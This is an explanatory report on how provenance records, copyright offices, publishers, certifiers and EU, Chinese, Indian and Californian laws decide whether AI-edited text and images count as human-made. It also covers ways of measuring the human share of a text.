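C2PA records can also cover text. The standard already supported PDF and Office files, and version 2.3 added plain text files in December 2025. In one of C2PA's examples, the record for a PDF marks paragraphs 3 to 5 of the first section as the work of an AI writing assistant. This would help with the problem of units, because an article with one generated paragraph in ten would no longer need a single label for the whole. But people often copy text from one program to another, and the record stays behind in the original file. Young and colleagues concentrate on images, audio and video, and regard text as still evolving.

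IPTC wrote its definitions for media, and they fit the five text cases unevenly. The spellchecked essay is human work as long as the spellchecker is not generative. The autocomplete email does not meet the requirement for non-generative tools if a language model supplied the phrases, even short ones. The polished essay counts as edited using generative AI. The chatbot regenerates the whole essay, so marking regions would help little unless the editor compared the two versions.

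A C2PA record can list translation as a change to the file, but the code for generative editing covers "augmentation, correction or enhancement", and none of these words really describes putting a Portuguese essay into English. The article from notes is also hard to classify. C2PA reserves "created using generative AI" for items that a model made entirely, without directly using existing media as primary inputs, and it is unclear whether a page of notes counts as such an input. The software can attach the notes and the prompt to the record, although C2PA warns that these may contain personal information. The software can also fill in an optional field for the level of human oversight, for which C2PA's example value is "prompt_guided". The person's later corrections appear as human edits, and the earlier entry for the model's draft remains in the chain.

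Some writing tools keep a different kind of record. Grammarly Authorship, launched in 2024, tracks a document as the writer works and sorts its text by whether the writer typed it, pasted it or produced it with an AI tool. Such a log can be good evidence of AI involvement, for example if it shows that the writer pasted 600 words from a chatbot at once. It can also make wholesale pasting look unlikely if it shows three hours of typing with pauses, deletions and rewritten sentences.

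A typing log can show how the characters got into a document but not where the words came from, so it leaves the question of contribution mostly open. A student can put a chatbot's essay on a second screen and type it out, and a program can imitate keystrokes. Steady typing with few revisions might reveal copying, but a patient copyist could add hesitations and mistakes. Nor does the log record what happens outside the program it monitors, such as a conversation with a chatbot that supplied the whole argument. A log could also wrongly attribute a writer's own sentences to AI if a chatbot transcribed them from handwritten notes, as one did for Cable.

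### When there is no record

Most files have no Content Credentials, because the standard is voluntary and records are easy to lose. C2PA warns that taking a screenshot or re-exporting a file can strip the record. Routine resizing or reformatting for the web can also strip an image's metadata, according to Fastly's *C2PA support enhancements available for all Image Optimizer customers*. Fastly sells a service that preserves the record, but it has to be in place everywhere the image passes through.

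Adoption is also limited among the tools that create content. C2PA launched a programme in June 2025 to test whether products implement the standard correctly, and 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest. Products can write records without passing, so the figure understates use, but other evidence also suggests that coverage is patchy. In a 2025 paper, Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38% of 50 widely used AI image generators. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable record until C2PA is more common. Even when a file has a record, some software may not be able to read it. Google's help page lists support for versions 2.1 and 2.2 but not for records that an app stores separately from the file.

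A missing record is therefore weak evidence in either direction. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 camera photographs, of which 950 have no record, and 1,000 generated pictures, of which 800 have none. A picture chosen at random from all 2,000 has a 50% chance of being generated. For one chosen from the 1,750 without records, the chance is 800/1,750, or about 46%, so the missing record hardly changes the odds. If cameras and platforms improved until only 100 of the photographs lacked a record, while the generated pictures stayed as they were, the chance would rise to 800/900, or 89%.

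C2PA advises treating content without valid credentials cautiously. That would be sound advice in the second situation, but in the first it would cast suspicion on nearly every photograph. Young and colleagues worry about this, particularly for people who film human rights abuses without access to the right equipment. They also expect viewers to grow more sceptical of unlabelled media as labels spread, whether or not labels have become common on real photographs.

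Records can also mislead when they are present. In 2025, a flaw in Nikon's Z6 III camera let someone combine an inauthentic image with a real photo and still get a valid signature, according to the Wikipedia article *Content Credentials*, and Nikon revoked the certificates. Young and colleagues describe a simpler forgery, in which an attacker takes a screen capture of a generated picture and signs it as a camera photo with a stolen certificate. The attacker may not need a stolen certificate, because a camera can take a real photo of a screen. Sony sells a *Camera Authenticity Solution* that can verify that the camera recorded a three-dimensional subject and not a flat image on a display.

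A watermark hidden in a picture can point to a stored copy of its record, so the record can be recovered if it is lost. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from signed records, watermarks and fingerprints (codes computed from the content to find similar copies). They found that high confidence is possible only if the file still contains a valid record that matches it, or if its watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches the file exactly. The watermark route works for a picture that has lost only its metadata, but not for one that a website has resized, because resizing changes the hash.

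Golaszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. Forgery matters less in a training set, where a few forged records among millions of files would do little harm. A trusted record with a capture code is a good reason to classify a photograph as human-originated, and a generative code is a good reason to look more closely. For data files such as spreadsheets, C2PA's *Digital Source Type* (2025) adds a separate code for AI-generated data. A rule that accepted only files with records would reject almost every photograph and document from before 2021, the material least likely to contain generative AI.

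## When do copyright offices, publishers and certifiers call a work human-made?

Content Credentials record what software did to a file. Copyright offices, bookshops and writers' organisations rarely have such a record, so they ask the author. Most of their rules depend on who produced the expression, meaning the work's particular words or lines rather than its ideas.

### The commissioned artist

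American copyright protects only work with a human author. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025), published after more than 10,000 public comments, explains how this rule applies to AI. It builds on two older principles, that copyright covers expression but not ideas or facts, and that it requires originality. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a "slight amount" of creativity is enough to meet the originality requirement, but hard work alone is not.

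The Office's treatment of prompts relies on cases about people who commissioned work from others. In one, a nonprofit conceived a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed suggestions, but a federal appeals court held that this did not make it an author, because suggestions are ideas. In another, a man had a printer rescale and print a collection of maps. He counted as the author because he had specified the result in such detail that the printer only had to transcribe it. The Office thinks someone who types a prompt is more like the nonprofit, since the model determines most of what the output looks like.

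To test how much control a prompt gives, the US Copyright Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, with detailed instructions about lighting and focus. The picture included the glasses and pipe but left out the detailed woodwork in the prompt, and a human hand was holding the newspaper. The prompt did not mention the cat's breed, pose or expression, so the model supplied them. A second run of the same prompt produced a very different cat. The Office concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone do not make anyone an author. In its view, revising a prompt many times does not change this, because each attempt produces another chance result and picking a favourite is not a creative act.

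Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, argued instead that a person whose instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their own conception should count as its author. Other critics pointed out that chance also plays a part in Jackson Pollock's paintings and in wildlife photographs from a stationary camera. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the layers and the movements of his own body, and that what matters is control, not predictability. This is a good answer to someone who typed one line, but a weaker one to someone who spent weeks steering a model towards a picture they already had in mind. The Office accepts that better technology could change its conclusion. Image generators have improved since January 2025, so the cat demonstration would probably be less striking today, although the same prompt still produces different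 pictures.

### What a person can still own

The Copyright Office distinguishes using AI as a tool from using it as a stand-in for human creativity, based on how a person uses the system rather than what kind of system it is. Using AI to assist does not affect copyright, and neither does asking a chatbot for song ideas or a preliminary outline, as long as the person then writes the work without copying the output into it. Commenters listed removing crowds from a scene as an established use of AI tools. The bystander photo, which gets a generative code under C2PA, would therefore probably keep its copyright.

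People can also hold copyright in the parts of their work that remain visible after a model has processed it. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with rosebuds growing out of it, gave the drawing to an image generator and asked for a photorealistic cyborg woman. The result, *Rose Enigma*, kept the outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems. In 2023 the Office registered it, but only for the "unaltered human pictorial authorship that is clearly perceptible" in the picture. Kashtanova gave up any claim to the realistic lips, the lighting and the shadows.

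Later that year the Office's Review Board refused to register an image called *Suryast*. The applicant had given an AI program a photograph to redraw in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and the Board found that the output did not clearly show the original photograph. In both cases a person supplied an original picture and a model redrew it, so the outcome depended on how much of the original a viewer could still see.

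Finally, a person can hold copyright in their creative selection, arrangement or modification of AI output. Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* combined the artist's text with images generated by Midjourney. The registration covers the text and the way Kashtanova chose and arranged the words and pictures, but not the individual images. Under the same approach, a film with AI-generated backgrounds can keep its copyright as a whole.

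Applicants to the U.S. Copyright Office must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and describe what they contributed. By January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works containing such material. It doesn't have to decide whether a whole work is human or synthetic, because it can protect the human parts and exclude the rest. A dataset with a single label for each item cannot separate the parts this way.

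### Unsettled in court, and different in China

Computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his program, the Creativity Machine, as its author. On 18 March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author. According to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*, the court declined to consider his argument that he was the author because he had built and used the program, since he had not raised it in time. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 2 March 2026, but it can still take up human authorship in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026). Thaler had said that he played no role in making the picture, so the ruling offers little guidance on works that people and models make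 together.

Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney and revised it in Photoshop. It won a digital art prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, but the Copyright Office refused to register it. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, Allen argues that the Office expects precise control from AI users, even though photographers get copyright when chance shapes the result. The government replies that his prompts were only ideas, and that he could have registered his Photoshop work if he had given up his claim to the AI-generated parts. Both sides completed their written arguments in 2026, and Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the case as undecided on 7 July.

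The Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite conclusion about prompts in *Li v. Liu* (November 2023). A man had made an image with the generator Stable Diffusion, using more than 150 prompts and then adjusting the result. The court also required a human author, but it found that his choices expressed his personality and made him the author. The decision does not bind other Chinese courts. Japan's 2024 guidelines similarly treat the number of attempts and the choice among outputs as relevant, while the U.S. Copyright Office dismisses both factors.

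British law goes further. As of January 2025, it protected works that a computer generated without a human author and gave the rights to whoever made the arrangements for creating them. Copyright status is a poor guide to whether data is human-originated, because the same picture could be protected in China or the United Kingdom but not in the United States.

### Amazon's first-draft rule

Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), has required authors to disclose AI-generated material since September 2023. Its current *Content Guidelines* class text, images and translations as AI-generated if an AI tool created the actual content, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". A work is AI-assisted, and needs no disclosure, if the author created the content and used AI to "edit, refine, error-check, or otherwise improve" it, or if AI supplied ideas and the author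 then wrote the text. *New KDP Guidelines Require Participants to Acknowledge AI-Generated Content* (Cader, 2023) quoted the same wording when the definition was new. Authors must disclose to Amazon, but the guidelines do not require them to tell readers.

Amazon's label does not depend on how much of the text AI wrote. Suppose two authors each publish a 2,000-word chapter. The first writes a draft and has a chatbot polish it, which replaces 1,200 of the words. The second has a chatbot write the draft and then replaces all but 200 of its words. Amazon classes the first chapter as AI-assisted, although 60% of its words come from a chatbot, and the second as AI-generated, although only 10% do.

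One defence of this result is that the first draft usually settles what a chapter covers and in what order, and later editing tends to stay within that plan. But Amazon would also class a chapter as AI-generated if the author gave the chatbot a detailed plan, or rewrote its draft so thoroughly that none of its structure remained. If an author writes a novel in Spanish and translates it with AI, the English edition is AI-generated too, even though the author produced the plot, characters and structure. Amazon already treats the translator's contribution as separate from the author's, since it requires translated books to credit their translator.

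### A certificate for human writing

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, takes a stricter line with its "Human Authored" mark, which authors can print on their books. In the Literary Hub article *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*, the Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, explained that "readers want books that are written by humans and not computers". The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* allows no more than a trivial amount of text that generative AI has written or modified. Authors may use:

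- spelling and grammar checkers that make changes at the level of single words, such as Microsoft Word's;
- AI help with the title, the table of contents or the index;
- AI for outlining and brainstorming "only at a very high level", if none of its text appears in the book.

A book loses its eligibility if AI added text, appreciably changed existing text, or rewrote whole sentences. Amazon would not ask for disclosure of that kind of editing.

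The Authors Guild's Human Authored mark had looser terms when it launched. Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Rolls Out Human Authored Certification Program* (2025) quotes the Guild as allowing AI "for brainstorming or research". After authors objected, the Guild removed "brainstorming" and "outlining" from the permitted uses. Its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* explains that the Guild had meant to follow the Copyright Office, but that a detailed AI outline could replace human creativity and strongly influence the finished manuscript. The Guild's FAQ now describes having AI develop plot and characters as outside the "spirit" of the mark, even if the author wrote every word.

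The Guild found that its members cared about who had the ideas as well as who wrote the words. Copyright law ignores ideas for a good reason, since nobody should own the plot about two lovers from feuding families, but readers may still care where a book's ideas came from. Someone who pays for a human-authored novel might feel cheated if a chatbot invented the story, but might not mind if a chatbot had tidied the prose of a memoir about the author's own life. None of these rules depends on effort. A person who spends a month refining prompts gets no American copyright in the picture, while a photographer can get it by spending a few moments choosing the angle and exposure.

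### Games and journals

Valve, which runs the game store Steam, has required developers since January 2024 to disclose content created with the help of AI tools, either during development or while the game is running. "With the help of" is broader than Amazon's wording and can include an artist's own drawing that AI has altered. In early 2026 Valve clarified that it is concerned with content that ships with the game and reaches players, such as art, sound, story and translation, not with tools that only make developers more efficient. Unlike Amazon, Steam shows the disclosures to customers.

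Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature* and thousands of other journals, asks researchers to document their use of language models but exempts "AI assisted copy editing". The exemption covers edits to human-written text for readability, style, grammar, spelling, punctuation and tone, including changes of wording and formatting. It excludes "generative editorial work and autonomous content creation", and authors must agree that the final text reflects their original work. A scientist could therefore have a chatbot rephrase most of a paper without declaring it. The same edits would disqualify a book from the Guild's mark, and the University of Birmingham forbids its students to accept changes of tone. Whether the text still reflects the original work depends on the effect of the edits, and busy authors can easily fail this requirement without noticing, as in the student essay whose conclusion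 a grammar edit reversed.

### Can anyone check who wrote the first draft?

Amazon's rule depends on whether the author or the model wrote first, which the finished text does not show. In the example of the two chapters, even a program that measured the exact share of model-written words would point to the wrong author. Saved drafts, chat histories or a typing log could show the order, but authors can withhold or fake them. Amazon KDP enforces its content guidelines as a whole with machine learning, other automation and human reviewers. It can ask for more information about a book and reject or remove titles, though authors may appeal. The guidelines do not include figures for how many undisclosed AI books this process has caught or how often it has wrongly accused a human author.

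In the month it introduced the disclosure rule, Amazon also cut the number of new titles a user could publish to three a day. According to Publishers Weekly's *KDP Will Limit Daily Number of New Titles*, Amazon had not yet seen a spike in publishing and made the change to protect against abuse. This limit is far easier to enforce than the disclosure rule because Amazon only has to count titles.

The Authors Guild says it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text. It relies on authors' declarations, backed by identity checks, a yearly limit on how many titles each author can register, a public database and a fee of $10 per title for non-members. Its main sanction is legal, since an author who uses its mark on an AI-written book breaches a licence and infringes a trademark. The Guild compares this to a publishing contract, in which authors promise that their work is original and publishers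 don't check beforehand. That may deter established writers, who have a reputation to lose. But someone still has to discover a false declaration, which is harder than discovering plagiarism because AI text has no original to find.

The Copyright Office first registered the whole *Zarya* comic book, then learned from the artist's social media posts that Midjourney had made the pictures. In 2023 it cancelled the registration and replaced it with the narrower one. Without those posts, the artist might still hold the original registration.

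### The five text cases

Amazon's and the Guild's rules are for books, so the table treats each text as if it were part of one.

| Test case | Copyright Office | Amazon | Authors Guild mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spellchecked essay | Full protection | AI-assisted | Eligible |
| Autocomplete email | Full protection, or close to it | Unclear | Eligible if the accepted phrases are trivial |
| Polished essay | Protection for the writer's surviving expression | AI-assisted | Ineligible if the chatbot rewrote sentences |
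| Translated essay | Full protection for the original, uncertain for the English version | AI-generated | Eligible for the original only |
| Article from notes | Protection for the person's edits and any surviving wording from the notes | AI-generated | Ineligible |

Amazon's rule doesn't make clear how to classify the autocomplete email. An AI tool created the accepted phrases, and the guidelines set no minimum amount. But a person wrote the text around them, and few authors would think to disclose the autocomplete. The Copyright Office and the Guild avoid this problem by ignoring trivial amounts of AI-generated text.

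The polished and translated essays are the hardest to reconcile. In both, a person writes a complete essay and a model then produces a new version of the whole text, but Amazon classes only the translation as AI-generated. The Copyright Office would ask how much of the writer's expression remains perceptible. A light polish leaves almost all of it, while a translation replaces every word but can keep the structure, the examples and perhaps the imagery. The Office does not say in its report how much protection those remaining elements would get. Its nearest example is a story that a model converts from the first person to the third, where the author keeps rights to any human expression that is still recognisable.

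For the article drafted from notes, the notes count as ideas under the Copyright Office's approach unless their wording survives, so the unedited draft has little or no protection. Copyright covers more of the article as the person rewrites more of it, and after a thorough rewrite they may own nearly all of it. Amazon's label stays the same however much they rewrite.

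## Which AI edits must be marked or disclosed by law?

The EU's AI Act (2024) starts with the company that makes the software, which can mark its output before anyone can hide where it came from. Publishers, by contrast, mostly have to take an author's word for how a text was produced. Article 50 of the Act covers text, pictures and sound, and it treats AI-edited items like AI-generated ones unless the edit is minor. Much of the work of implementing it has gone into deciding which edits count as minor.

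### A duty for toolmakers and a duty for publishers

Article 50 first requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the EU market, to mark any audio, images, video or text that their systems generate or alter. Software must be able to read the mark, which could be signed metadata or a hidden watermark, and providers must make sure people can detect it. They need not mark the output if the system only performs "an assistive function for standard editing", or if it does not substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. There is also an exception for police work.

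The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication, for example by correcting its grammar, without generating anything new. Work that mixes human and AI material counts as synthetic once the AI does more than standard editing, and the Commission sets no minimum share. In the earlier example of 1,000 articles, each with one chatbot paragraph in ten, every article would count as synthetic, although the chatbot's provider can mark only the chatbot's paragraph.

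The Commission excludes single words, image captions and other very short strings from the marking duty, as well as output that only other machines read. It also excludes source code, including comments. A dataset of software will therefore contain few marks, however much of it a model wrote.

Article 50 also covers deployers, the people and organisations that use AI professionally. They must tell their audience when they publish a deep fake, or an AI-generated or AI-altered text on a matter of public interest, and the label must be noticeable without special software. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, from May 2026, give the example of a family Christmas card with deep fakes of the household. The sender does not have to label the card, but the tool's provider still has to mark the picture.

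Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking output from generative systems already on the market, but deployers had no such transition. Nobody has to mark older output retroactively, though a text on a matter of public interest needs a label if someone generated it before August and published it afterwards. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Because the duties are this recent, people sorting data can't use a missing mark to tell whether material from before the second half of 2026 was made with AI.

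### The abandoned taxonomy

The Act does not define standard editing. While the Commission worked on guidelines, a group of independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice. Their first draft, the European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza nei contenuti generati* (December 2025), divided AI work into two classes for deployers' labels. "Fully AI-generated content" came from the system "without human authored authentic content", such as an article or picture made from a prompt. "AI-assisted content" combined human and AI work, and the AI's part had to affect something such as the meaning, factual accuracy or emotional tone. For text, the AI had to have a substantial impact on the content.

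Both classes required an icon that would show the class. Items with a lighter AI contribution needed no icon, so the line between "assisted" and "no icon" already depended on the effect of the AI's contribution.

The "assisted" class was very broad. Its examples included object removal, chatbot rewrites of a person's text, face swaps, cloned voices, and edits that look trivial but change the context, such as removing background noise so that an interview seems to have taken place somewhere else. A newspaper that let a chatbot rewrite half an article would have used the same label as an advertiser who put a celebrity's face on another body.

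The experts dropped both classes from the next version, the European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The Commission's notice of 5 March, *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), described the taxonomy as "completely removed" and the new text as more flexible. The experts' introduction gives a more specific reason, that the Commission's guidelines would deal with the scope of key definitions and exceptions.

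*What Counts as AI-Generated?*, a commentary AI Central published that month, offered a less kind explanation. It suggested that the drafters had tried and failed to define the scheme's most important boundary, then removed the definition. It also complained that deployers now had to decide when a label was due without any criteria. That complaint was fair in March and remained so until the Commission published its draft guidelines in May.

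The second draft kept parts of the distinction. Labels could read "Generated with AI" or "Manipulated with AI", and providers were to record in a file's metadata whether AI had generated or manipulated the content. This metadata could be useful for sorting data, because a filter could keep AI-edited essays and discard AI-generated ones.

The final code appeared on 10 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed it as adequate. The final guidelines, which are also not binding, followed on 20 July, 13 days before the duties began. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

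### From the May draft to the July text

The guidelines explain the exceptions mostly through two lists of examples, one of edits that need no mark and one of edits that do. Several examples moved from one list to the other between the draft and the final version.

| Edit | Draft, May 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a text | Mark | Exempt |
| Summarising a text | Mark | Mark |
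| Minor stylistic polishing | Not listed | Exempt |
| Paraphrasing or rewriting a text | Not listed | Mark if it changes style, structure and meaning |
| Colourising a black-and-white picture | Mark | Exempt |
| Deleting or obscuring a background | Mark | Exempt |
| Removing an object | Mark | Mark if it changes meaning and substance |
| Adding an object | Mark | Mark if it changes meaning and substance |
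| Blurring faces | Mark | Exempt |

Both versions use the same general test, under which editing stops being standard if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". The Commission still reached different answers in May and July, which suggests that the wording alone does little to determine the outcome.

Exempting translation is the most consequential change for text. The exemption fits the part of the test about preserving meaning, since a good translation does that, but translation also replaces every word and much of the style. Amazon reached the opposite result by looking at who produced the words. The Commission kept summaries on the list of edits that need a mark, perhaps because summarizing involves choosing what to leave out.

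Colourising is harder to defend. A black-and-white photograph does not record whether a coat was red or green, so the model has to supply a colour, and under a rule based on where the content came from, that colour is synthetic. The Commission does not explain the change. It may have reasoned that colourised pictures rarely mislead anyone about what happened, which is the main risk the Act addresses. That reasoning is less helpful to someone who wants photographs that show the original colours.

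The draft rule required marking any deletion of an object or other visible information. Under the final rule, marking depends on whether the deletion matters. The final rule fits the law's purpose better, but software cannot apply it automatically, as it could have applied the draft rule.

### How much polishing is too much?

The European Commission exempts "minor stylistic polishing" that leaves the substance, meaning, style and messaging of a text unchanged. This condition only makes sense as a matter of degree. Taken literally, it would exempt almost nothing, because polishing that leaves the style unchanged is hard to imagine.

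The student's essay about the main street might contain the sentence "Cars makes the street so loud that nobody can talk." Changing "makes" to "make" is grammar correction and needs no mark. Changing the sentence to "The cars are so loud that nobody on the street can talk" is probably minor polishing. Changing it to "Incessant traffic has silenced the street" keeps roughly the same meaning but changes the style. This last version needs a mark under the general test, which joins its terms with "or", so a material change of style is enough. But in the Commission's example of rewriting that needs a mark, the rewriting changes style, structure and meaning. A provider could therefore argue that a new style needs no mark as long as the meaning survives. The test should probably prevail because the examples are meant to illustrate it, but nobody will know until a regulator or court decides a case.

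It is also unclear whose reading counts. For deep fakes, the Commission tells deployers to consider the whole foreseeable audience, including children and older people. It specifies no audience for a polished essay. The experiment on opinion pieces described earlier suggests that the choice of audience matters, because writers and readers interpreted the model's versions differently.

Mistakes by AI tools also make marking difficult. In the student essay about self-driving cars, a tool asked to correct grammar reversed the conclusion. Grammar correction is on the exempt list, but this edit should be marked because it changed the meaning. The provider would have to detect the error to mark it, and if it could detect the error, it would do better to prevent it.

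A chatbot can write an essay in one reply and fix commas in the next. The Commission applies the marking duty to each output, so the essay needs a mark and the corrected commas do not. To follow this exactly, a provider would need a program that compares the user's text with the model's version and judges whether the difference is substantial. Counting changed words would not work, because a translation changes all of them and is exempt, while adding a single "not" can reverse an argument. The guidelines do not prevent a provider from marking every reply, which would be much simpler. But marks would then also appear on lightly edited human writing, and a company that used them to filter its training data would lose some text that the law does not treat as synthetic.

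### Text on matters of public interest

The duty to tell readers about AI text is narrower than the duty to mark it. It covers text that a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read, whether or not they pay, and that informs them about something relevant to society, such as politics, health or the environment. This includes local matters. One of the Commission's examples is an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, so a published essay on closing the main street would also qualify. The duty does not cover fantasy novels or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it.

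A deployer can leave out the label if two conditions hold. First, a person with relevant knowledge, or an editor with the power to change or reject the text, must have examined its substance, including its facts. Second, someone must hold legal responsibility for the publication, and readers should easily be able to find out who that is. A spelling check or a quick approval is not enough to meet the first condition. If a colleague has an AI tool reformulate an article after an editor approves it, the exception no longer applies.

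Under Amazon's rule, a chatbot's draft never becomes the author's own work, however much it is edited. The EU's rule for public-interest text lets a newspaper print a summary written entirely by a model, with no label, if an editor has checked it. An editor who verifies the facts and takes responsibility for them gives readers much of the protection a human author would, but the words are still the model's, so an unlabelled article in a well-run newspaper is poor evidence that a person wrote it.

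Human review does not exempt a provider from adding the hidden mark, so the same summary can carry a mark that software can read but no label for readers. A translation may need a label even though the provider need not mark it. The European Commission's examples of texts that need no label because someone checked them include an article that a person wrote and AI helped to translate, which implies that the same translation would need a label without that review. The Act's wording allows for this, because the exceptions for standard editing and unchanged meaning apply only to the provider's duty to mark, not to the deployer's duty to label.

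### The eight cases under the EU rules

The table assumes that a professional publishes each item and that each text concerns a matter of public interest, except the email, which is private.

| Test case | Must the provider mark it? | Must the publisher label it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spellchecked essay | No | No |
| Autocomplete email | Probably not | No |
| Polished essay | Case by case | Case by case, and not after human review |
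| Translated essay | No | Apparently yes, unless a person reviewed it |
| Article from notes | Yes | Yes, unless a person reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |
| Night photo | No, if the phone only merges frames | No |
| 100x zoom photo | Case by case | Case by case |
| Bystander photo | Case by case | Usually not |

The email written with autocomplete probably doesn't need a mark, because each suggestion is a short string of the kind the Commission leaves out of scope. The provider's duty applies to each output separately, even if the email contains dozens of accepted phrases. If the software drafts the entire email, the text needs a mark.

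The article from notes still needs a mark after the person edits it, because mixed content counts as synthetic, but the edits may remove the need for a label. The Commission does not say that the reviewer and the writer must be different people. Its example of a book that fails the test is a self-published, AI-generated book on climate change that nobody competent has reviewed. A knowledgeable author who checks every claim in the chatbot's draft and publishes it under their own name might therefore not need a label.

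The night photo doesn't need a mark for noise reduction or for recording a real scene. Extreme lightening needs a mark if it changes what the picture conveys, so a photo that a phone brightened until midnight looked like afternoon could need one.

The 100x zoom photo would have been easier to classify under the May draft, which always required a mark for adding "information not present in the original image". The final text exempts sharpening "for enhanced clarity" and filling in pixels for the same purpose, as long as the edit is not substantive. A phone may use the same AI model to generate fur on a distant deer and a number on a distant licence plate, but the fur is probably exempt and the number should not be, because anyone who reads the plate will draw a false conclusion from it.

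The same question applies to the bystander photo. Between the May draft and the final text, the Commission added "removing passerby" to its examples of background changes that may be too insignificant to make a picture a deep fake. It warns that substantial changes to the background of a news photograph are more serious. On this reading, removing a tourist from a hotel advertisement would not make it a deep fake, but removing the only other person present from a picture of a crime scene would. The provider of the editing tool cannot tell which kind of edit the user is making, so it is safer to mark both.

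### China, India and California

China has required labels on AI content since 1 September 2025, under its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content. The measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes that someone has "generated or synthesised" with AI. They build on the country's 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", which cover technologies for enhancing images, restoring images and changing the style of a text. Under those rules, providers must add an unobtrusive mark to content that people generate or edit with their services, with no exception for standard editing like the EU's. The duty to add a conspicuous label is narrower, applying where the public might be misled, and its wording refers to services that generate content or "significantly" change it. An essay polished with AI could therefore need a hidden mark in China but not a visible one.

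The Chinese measures also give platforms three levels of certainty. A platform tells users that an item is AI-generated if the file's metadata contains a mark, that it may be AI-generated if only the person posting it has declared so, and that it is suspected of being AI-generated if the platform itself finds traces of generation. Few other legal schemes allow anything between yes and no, though these levels measure how good the evidence is rather than how much the AI did.

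In February 2026, India added a definition of "synthetically generated information" to its rules for online platforms. It covers sound and pictures, but not text, that a computer has created or altered so that they appear real and show a person or event in a way that people are likely to take for the real thing. The rules exempt "routine or good-faith editing", such as colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression, if it "does not materially alter, distort, or misrepresent" the substance, context or meaning. A separate exemption covers improvements to accessibility, quality or translation that do not change the material parts. India's test is close to the EU's effect test, but it does not depend on style, and the editing exemption matters only if the picture looks real.

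California's AI Transparency Act also leaves out text. It applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users, and a 2025 amendment moved its start to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. Providers must give users the option to add a visible disclosure to images, video or audio that the system "created or altered", and they must put a hidden disclosure in content the system "created". The statute has no list of exempt edits. It is unclear whether the hidden disclosure is required when a generative tool only retouches a photograph. The duty mentions only creation, but the disclosure must record the time of the content's "creation or alteration".

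From January 2027, the amendment requires large platforms to show users when provenance data indicates that a generative system "generated or substantially altered" an item. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must also give buyers in California the option to embed a record that the device captured the picture. The bystander photo could then carry both a capture record from the phone and a disclosure from the editing tool, and a platform would have to decide whether erasing one passer-by was a substantial alteration.

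## How can the human share of a text be measured?

Both the EU's marking duty and California's platform rule depend on whether an AI's changes were substantial, but neither law defines "substantial" numerically. Researchers can calculate the human share of a text if they have everything the person gave the model, everything the model returned and the text the person finally used. They have tried counting words, comparing meanings and measuring information, and these methods can give widely different results for the same text.

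### Counting words

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

similarity = 1 − d(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

Here a is the person's version, b is the edited version, d is the edit distance in words, and |a| and |b| are the word counts of the two versions. The student's sentence "Cars makes the street so loud that nobody can talk" has ten words. Correcting "makes" takes one replacement, so the similarity is 0.9. Rewriting the sentence as "The cars are so loud that nobody on the street can talk" takes seven edits, for a similarity of about 0.42. Rewriting it as "Incessant traffic has silenced the street" takes ten edits, for a similarity of 0, although the new sentence makes much the same point.

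Edit distance compares two texts and ignores how the words got there. Jelson, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *NIRVANA*, instead logged every keystroke and paste while 77 American college students wrote an essay with ChatGPT available. They calculated a human contribution ratio:

HCR = (HA − HD) / ((HA − HD) + (GP − GD))

HA is the number of words the student added, and HD is how many of those the student deleted. GP is the number of words pasted from ChatGPT, and GD is how many of those the student deleted. If a student writes 300 words, has ChatGPT polish them, and replaces the draft with the 300-word result, the ratio is 0/300, or zero, even though the argument is the student's own.

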